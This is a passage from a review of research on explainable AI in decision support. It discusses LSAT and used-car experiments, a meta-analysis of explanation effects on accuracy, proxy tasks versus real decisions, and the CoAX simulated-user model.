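The experiment has a two-by-two design, but both additions changed what people could read about the advice, so it doesn't separate the effect of a module from that of an interface. It also found no clear interaction. The separate judgments added 1.4 points to accuracy without explanations and 3.0 with them. Mishra and colleagues calculate that with 60 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.7 points. By the standard error formulas above, an interaction would have to be about twice as large for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

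Cohen and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups. Each student answered ten questions with help from an AI that answered six of them correctly. The last column below is stricter than an override rate because students had to reject the AI's wrong answer and find the right one.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
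|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations had the best results in both columns. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy, scoring 72.5% against its 60%. On visual puzzles, however, the rate of recovery from errors was lowest with language model explanations, at 16.2% compared with 37.5% for probabilities, though the difference was not statistically significant.

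Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare an argument about an LSAT question directly with the text, but she has to match sentences to shapes to follow an explanation of a visual puzzle. The experiments can't confirm this, because the verbal and visual experiments also used different AI models. Within the visual experiment, the AI's answers also came from different models depending on the type of help.

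The LSAT result also rests on few errors. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, giving 80 chances to recover. Students recovered 38 times with the language model's explanations and 22 times with only the AI's answers. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one set may be a mistake. A larger experiment should repeat the comparison before designers rely on it.

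### What averages over many studies hide

Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg combined the results of 33 studies from 27 papers. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, put them on a common scale by dividing each difference in accuracy by the spread of individual scores:

standardized difference = difference between the group averages / standard deviation

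| AI with explanations, compared with | Participants | Standardized difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of individual accuracy was 11.5 points. On that scale, an AI with explanations would raise accuracy by about 6 points compared with no help, but by only about 1 point compared with the same AI without explanations, so most of the benefit comes from the predictions.

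Even that may overstate the benefit of explanations. The standardized benefit of adding them was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero. The average was 0.11 for feature-importance methods, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types were not significant.

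An average near zero doesn't mean that explanations leave people's behavior unchanged. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and explanations raise agreement with its right answers by 4 points while lowering the override of its wrong answers by 12. The change in accuracy is:

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0

Haag's meta-analysis combined results for overall accuracy and did not separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, so it would show no effect in this case, even though users now catch far fewer errors.

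The categories also do not distinguish between interfaces. A static SHAP chart and a chatbot that answers questions about SHAP values would both count as showing the importance of features. If the chatbot increased overreliance and the chart did not, the category's average would not show the difference. Haag also had to exclude tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating apartment prices, and studies in which people predicted the model's output. The results therefore do not cover simulatability.

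In a search for studies that test explanations, Haag and an assistant assessed 444 reports in full. They excluded 101 that did not measure how well people performed a task and 82 that lacked a suitable control group. Many of the rest compared a new explanation with no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues criticize this design because it can't distinguish the effect of good content from the effect of merely having an explanation.

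Shymanski and colleagues report that a survey by Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan found satisfaction and task performance to be the most common measures. Schuff and colleagues cite a later review of 73 papers, in which Kim and colleagues found that methods varied widely and counted 30 separate components of evaluation, including explanation quality, people's interaction with the system and their performance. If one team measures satisfaction with a dashboard and another measures the accuracy of people using a chatbot, their results can't show which interface is better.

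### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Many experimenters ask people to predict a model's output. This is a *proxy task*, a simpler substitute for the decision the system is meant to support. It is practical because the model's output is the correct answer in every case, so researchers don't need to know whether a borrower repaid or what illness a patient had, and because people without specialist training can take part. The task also tests understanding directly, whereas someone can make good decisions with a model just by copying its output.

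The task's weakness is that it gives participants full marks for predicting a wrong output. It also directs their attention to the model when they may need to look at the case. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who predicted the model's outputs best were no better than others at correcting its worst mistake.

Asking participants for real decisions creates a different problem, because good models make few errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, someone who judges 20 cases will see one error on average. Researchers therefore choose sets of cases with higher error rates, 25% in the used-car experiment and 40% in the LSAT experiment. Seeing this many errors may make participants more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

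The decisions in these experiments also differ from real ones. The used-car participants received a fixed payment of £2.50 and did not buy anything, so they lost nothing by making a mistake. Cohen and colleagues gave students a reason to be careful by paying them for each right answer, but answering an LSAT question still has little in common with working on a legal case.

Researchers could test failure prediction more directly by recording a person's own answer, showing her the model's output and asking whether the output is wrong. They could vary the module and the interface and count the errors she catches and her false alarms. Asking the question would make her more alert, a problem the Tug of War experiment also had, so a second group could make the decision without any mention of errors. The difference between the groups would show how many errors people can recognize but normally overlook.

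### Simulated users

Testing every module with every interface soon requires many participants. Four modules and four interfaces make 16 combinations, which would take 960 participants at 60 per combination. Researchers have therefore tried to simulate users in software.

CoAX is a program that imitates how people learn to predict a model from examples and explanations. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, began by asking 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's labels for rows in a table, such as wines with five chemical measurements. The students had one of two kinds of explanation, or none:

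- *attribution* gives each feature a positive or negative score, depending on which label it supports;
- *importance* keeps only the positive scores and replaces the negative ones with zero.

With attribution, all the students used roughly the same method, adding up the bars on each side and choosing the label with the larger total. With importance, some looked for earlier examples with similar values in the most important features, and others tried to work out which label each feature supported. A few mistakenly looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the wine's actual measurements. Some gave up on the explanations.

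The researchers turned these strategies into a program with an imperfect memory. When it meets a new case, it recalls earlier examples and gives each one a weight:

weight = e^(−α × distance) / √(time since the example)

The distance is how much the two cases differ, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose the program has two wines in memory that are equally similar to the new one. It received the first, with label 1, one minute ago and the second, with label 2, four minutes ago. The older memory counts half as much, so the program chooses label 1 with probability two thirds. It also forgets an example completely once the memory becomes too weak.

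Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted the program to the answers of 335 people in an online study. The average accuracy of the simulated users had a correlation of 0.988 with that of the real ones. In 22% to 35% of the test sessions with importance scores, people's answers best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation, which plausibly explains why some people did badly.

The close match is limited evidence for the program, because the researchers gave the simulated users the same mix of strategies as the real ones and estimated both that mix and the memory settings from the real users' answers. Predicting the results of a new experiment in advance would be a stronger test. The program also has more adjustable settings than some simpler alternatives. On a measure that penalizes extra settings, a small neural network fitted people's answers to attribution explanations better than CoAX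 did, although the paper's table highlights CoAX.

The researchers next used CoAX for experiments that would be expensive to run with people. One experiment combined four explanation methods, including SHAP, with the two formats, using 100 simulated users for each combination. All four methods worked better when the simulated users saw negative scores as well as positive ones. The experiment resembles a test of modules and interfaces, because a designer could remove the negative scores in either the module or the interface. The result also supports the suspicion that Schuff and colleagues' displays left out useful information by not showing the direction of each word's effect.

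CoAX can't compare a chart with a dialog, however, because it receives the scores as exact numbers. It doesn't simulate users misreading a bar, overlooking a warning or wondering what to ask. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that visual design can affect how people interpret an explanation, and suggest adding a model of perception. They also stress that simulations are for forming hypotheses, which only studies with real users can confirm.

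The program has only the strategies its designers gave it, and those strategies came from 20 university students. Doctors or loan officers may reason differently. The program also predicts what an AI will answer, not whether the answer is wrong. To simulate failure prediction, it would need its own knowledge of wines, patients or borrowers.

Language models are more flexible simulated users because they can read almost any explanation and ask questions about it. But they can be poor substitutes for people, as they were when judging GPT-4's explanations.

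The cheapest way to use simulated users is to narrow the choice of modules before recruiting people, but this could eliminate the best module. In the two-by-two example, if the simulation included only the chart, users of module B would catch 31% of errors and users of module A 30%. A team might reasonably drop module B as not worth the cost, and never discover that its users catch 50% with a dialog.
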